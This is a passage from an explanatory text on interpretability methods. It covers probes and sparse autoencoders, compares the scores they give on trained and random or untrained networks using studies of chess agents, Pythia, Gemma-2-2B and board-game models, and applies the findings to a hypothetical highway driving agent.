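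Their earlier agents on small boards developed less uniformly. In the 4×5 agent, material advantage became readable first, followed by a threat to the opponent's queen after about 30 rounds of training and an available checkmate after about 50. In the 6×6 agent, two concepts were readable before training. That agent had a larger network with skip connections and played on a bigger board, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to size.

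The 4×5 agent also never strongly represented being in check, although it drew almost every game, which is the correct result on that board. A low probe score therefore doesn't show that an agent lacks an ability. The agent may represent the information in a form the probe can't detect, or it may not need the information.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Four of its 18 layers were probed for six strategic concepts, such as a knight outpost (a well-protected knight deep in enemy territory). Accuracy was as high as 85% in the early layers and typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15. If the labels were balanced, the corrected score would fall from 0.7 to between 0 and 0.3.

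Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do and that later layers drift away from human concepts. But the early layers are also closest to the input, and probe accuracy might fall with depth in an untrained network too, as it did when random layers processed the place names. Because Lomasov and colleagues examined only the trained network, their results don't show what was readable before training or what the network learned.

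The choice of probe also made a large difference. For knight outposts, three kinds of probe were right 84%, 80% and 62% of the time. The 62% probe was the most flexible and could in principle have given the same answers as the one that scored 80%, so it probably scored low because it was hard to train on so few positions.

Probes trained on standard chess lost roughly 1 to 12 percentage points of accuracy when tested on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces. The researchers take this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the network may represent the concepts well in both games, and a probe trained only on standard positions may not transfer.

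### How sparse autoencoders find and label features

A probe can find only concepts that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a longer list of features $f(x)$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder weights $W_e$ determine when each feature is active, and each column of the decoder weights $W_d$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. A standard version minimises the average of

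$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2 + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity. Some versions replace the second term by keeping only the $k$ strongest features. An autoencoder for the small highway agent's 300 activations might have 4,800 features, with 20 active in a typical scene.

Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers give a language model the passages that activate a feature most and have it write a description, such as "words about economic development". To score the description, they mark words in other passages, some where the feature was active and some where it wasn't, and ask a language model which marks fit the description. The score is the chance that the model rates a correct mark above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.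 A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but the feature may not result from training.

### Trained and random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of the models:

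| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Before training | All weights, as they were at the first step of training |
| Fully re-randomised | All weights, including the word embeddings, but each weight matrix keeps the mean and variance it had after training |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but the trained input and output embeddings stay |
| Noise control | No weights. Each word's embedding is replaced by new random numbers every time the word occurs |

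The researchers trained autoencoders for each version on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had activations, with 32 active at a time. A language model with 70 billion parameters then described and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained one. On the largest model, the random and trained networks' results overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The autoencoders also often rebuilt the activations of both kinds of network similarly well. The two re-randomised networks resembled the trained network more than the network from before training did, possibly because they kept the size of the trained weights.

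The noise control shows that the scoring method doesn't give everything a high score. In the random networks, unlike in the noise control, the same word always enters as the same vector, and this may be enough to produce features that are easy to describe. In the largest model before training, one feature responded to the word "trainers" whether it meant people, machines or shoes.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity on token $t$, the entropy in bits is:

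$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. Average entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, as it would if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random networks. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the noise control had it too. But some features of the trained network had both high entropy and an accurate description, and the researchers concluded that only trained networks produce such complex features. They stress that their results are a criticism of average scores and don't show that autoencoders miss what a trained network has learned.

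### How the comparison changes with size

At the smallest Pythia size, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed in the larger models. An earlier study of a one-layer language model had found a clear difference between trained and random networks. A researcher who tested only small models could therefore conclude that the scores reflect what a network has learned, and then use them on a large model, where they barely do.

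The evidence suggests this trend but does not firmly establish it. Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with several random seeds only for the smallest model, and even there they describe some results as similar for trained and random networks. They also used larger autoencoders for larger models. They suggest that larger autoencoders have more specific features, which are easier to describe, so autoencoder size may explain part of the trend.

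An evaluator can look for the same problem in the highway agent by repeating the probe comparison at every size. The first row of this invented example uses the scores from earlier:

| Parameters | Trained network | Average untrained network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 1 million | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 10 million | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

Scores rise faster with network size for untrained networks than for trained ones, and at 10 million parameters the probe gives almost no information about training. A developer who reported only the trained scores could wrongly claim that the method works better on larger networks. The evaluator needs new untrained networks at each size, because the large agent's 0.91 would look impressive next to the average for small untrained networks.

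The difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores may also shrink because no score can exceed 1. Testers can check this by using a harder concept or a probe limited to a few activations. If the difference then grows, the original test was too easy. If it doesn't, the method probably can't detect what the trained network learned about the concept.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead of the network

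In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 features into 100 numbers, and some features were much rarer than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

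The features they recovered were almost all common. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because the highway agent's response to a parked car might depend on a feature that is active in one scene out of 10,000. An autoencoder could leave out that feature and still reconstruct the activations well.

The researchers then used activations from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to compare ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random decoder directions, and the second had fixed random encoder weights. In the third, each decoder direction could change but had to stay close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The table gives results for one type of autoencoder, averaged over three training runs.

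| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Accuracy in detecting a concept from one feature | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test changes one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether related facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. Descriptions of features from the best restricted version scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for those from the fully trained autoencoder.

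Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the restricted versions match fully trained autoencoders. Across models and layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variation explained, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. No restricted version did well on every measure, and the best scores for detecting concepts and for editing came from different versions.

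The version that stayed close to its random start could also learn more than its name suggests. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start can still turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

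The versions with fully random parts are a better test of the scores. A random decoder greatly reduced the variation explained and the editing score but barely affected concept detection. The researchers suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. If an evaluator searches the highway agent's 4,800 features for the best match for "car alongside", a good match is weak evidence unless it clearly beats the best match from a random autoencoder.

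### A clearer difference in board games

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger difference between trained and random networks. The study used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. Each model saw only lists of moves and learned to predict the next one.

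Instead of asking whether features were easy to describe, the researchers checked them against facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Their coverage score finds the best-matching feature for each fact $g$ in a set $\mathcal{G}$ and averages the results:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{i,t} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Here $\phi_{i,t}$ is 1 when feature $i$ is above a fraction $t$ of its maximum, and 0 otherwise. The $F_1$ score combines the share of cases marked 1 that are right with the share of true cases found. The second score, reconstruction, measures how well the features together recover the whole board. It uses only features that were right at least 95% of the time on a separate set of games.

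| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders recovered almost none of the board from random networks and most of it from trained ones. The size of this gap depends on the score used, since the random Othello network had about half the coverage of the trained one. The probes recovered information from the trained networks that the autoencoders missed.

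The result is probably clearer in part because a list of moves doesn't directly show where the pieces are, so the network has to learn to compute their positions. A feature for the word "trainers", by contrast, needs no learning. Heap and colleagues suggest another reason. Meaningful concepts in language tend to be rare, which suits a sparse autoencoder, but useful concepts in board games need not be. Karvonen and colleagues used one network size for both games, so their results don't show whether the difference would hold in larger networks.

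### What is still uncertain for control agents

None of these experiments fitted sparse autoencoders to both trained and untrained control agents of several sizes. Heap's and Korznikov's teams studied language models, and Karvonen's board-game models learned to predict moves rather than to earn rewards. AlphaZero, Leela and the small-board agents learned by reinforcement, but the experiments on them used probes rather than sparse autoencoders.

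The highway agent could resemble either group. It receives the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly, so an untrained network could easily have features such as "third vehicle is fast", just as untrained language models have features for single words. But the agent has 25 continuous inputs instead of thousands of distinct words, and Heap and colleagues' explanation may depend partly on the structure of language. The problem may not be limited to text, though, because in their experiments with artificial data, small random networks produced fairly sparse outputs even from unstructured noise.

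Evaluators would also have to adapt the measurements. A language model can score the agent's features only if someone captions the scenes, and the captions could make a feature seem more meaningful than it is. Token entropy has no direct equivalent, but evaluators could check how well a single input predicts each feature. A feature that only tracks the third vehicle's speed would correspond to a language model's feature for a single word.

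Checking features against known facts, as in the board games, seems more promising because the simulator can supply the answers. The facts should require some calculation, such as whether moving left now would force another car to brake. Testers could measure coverage of these facts in trained and untrained agents at all three sizes. If a feature stands out in the trained agent, they could then change its value during a drive and see whether the car still moves left.
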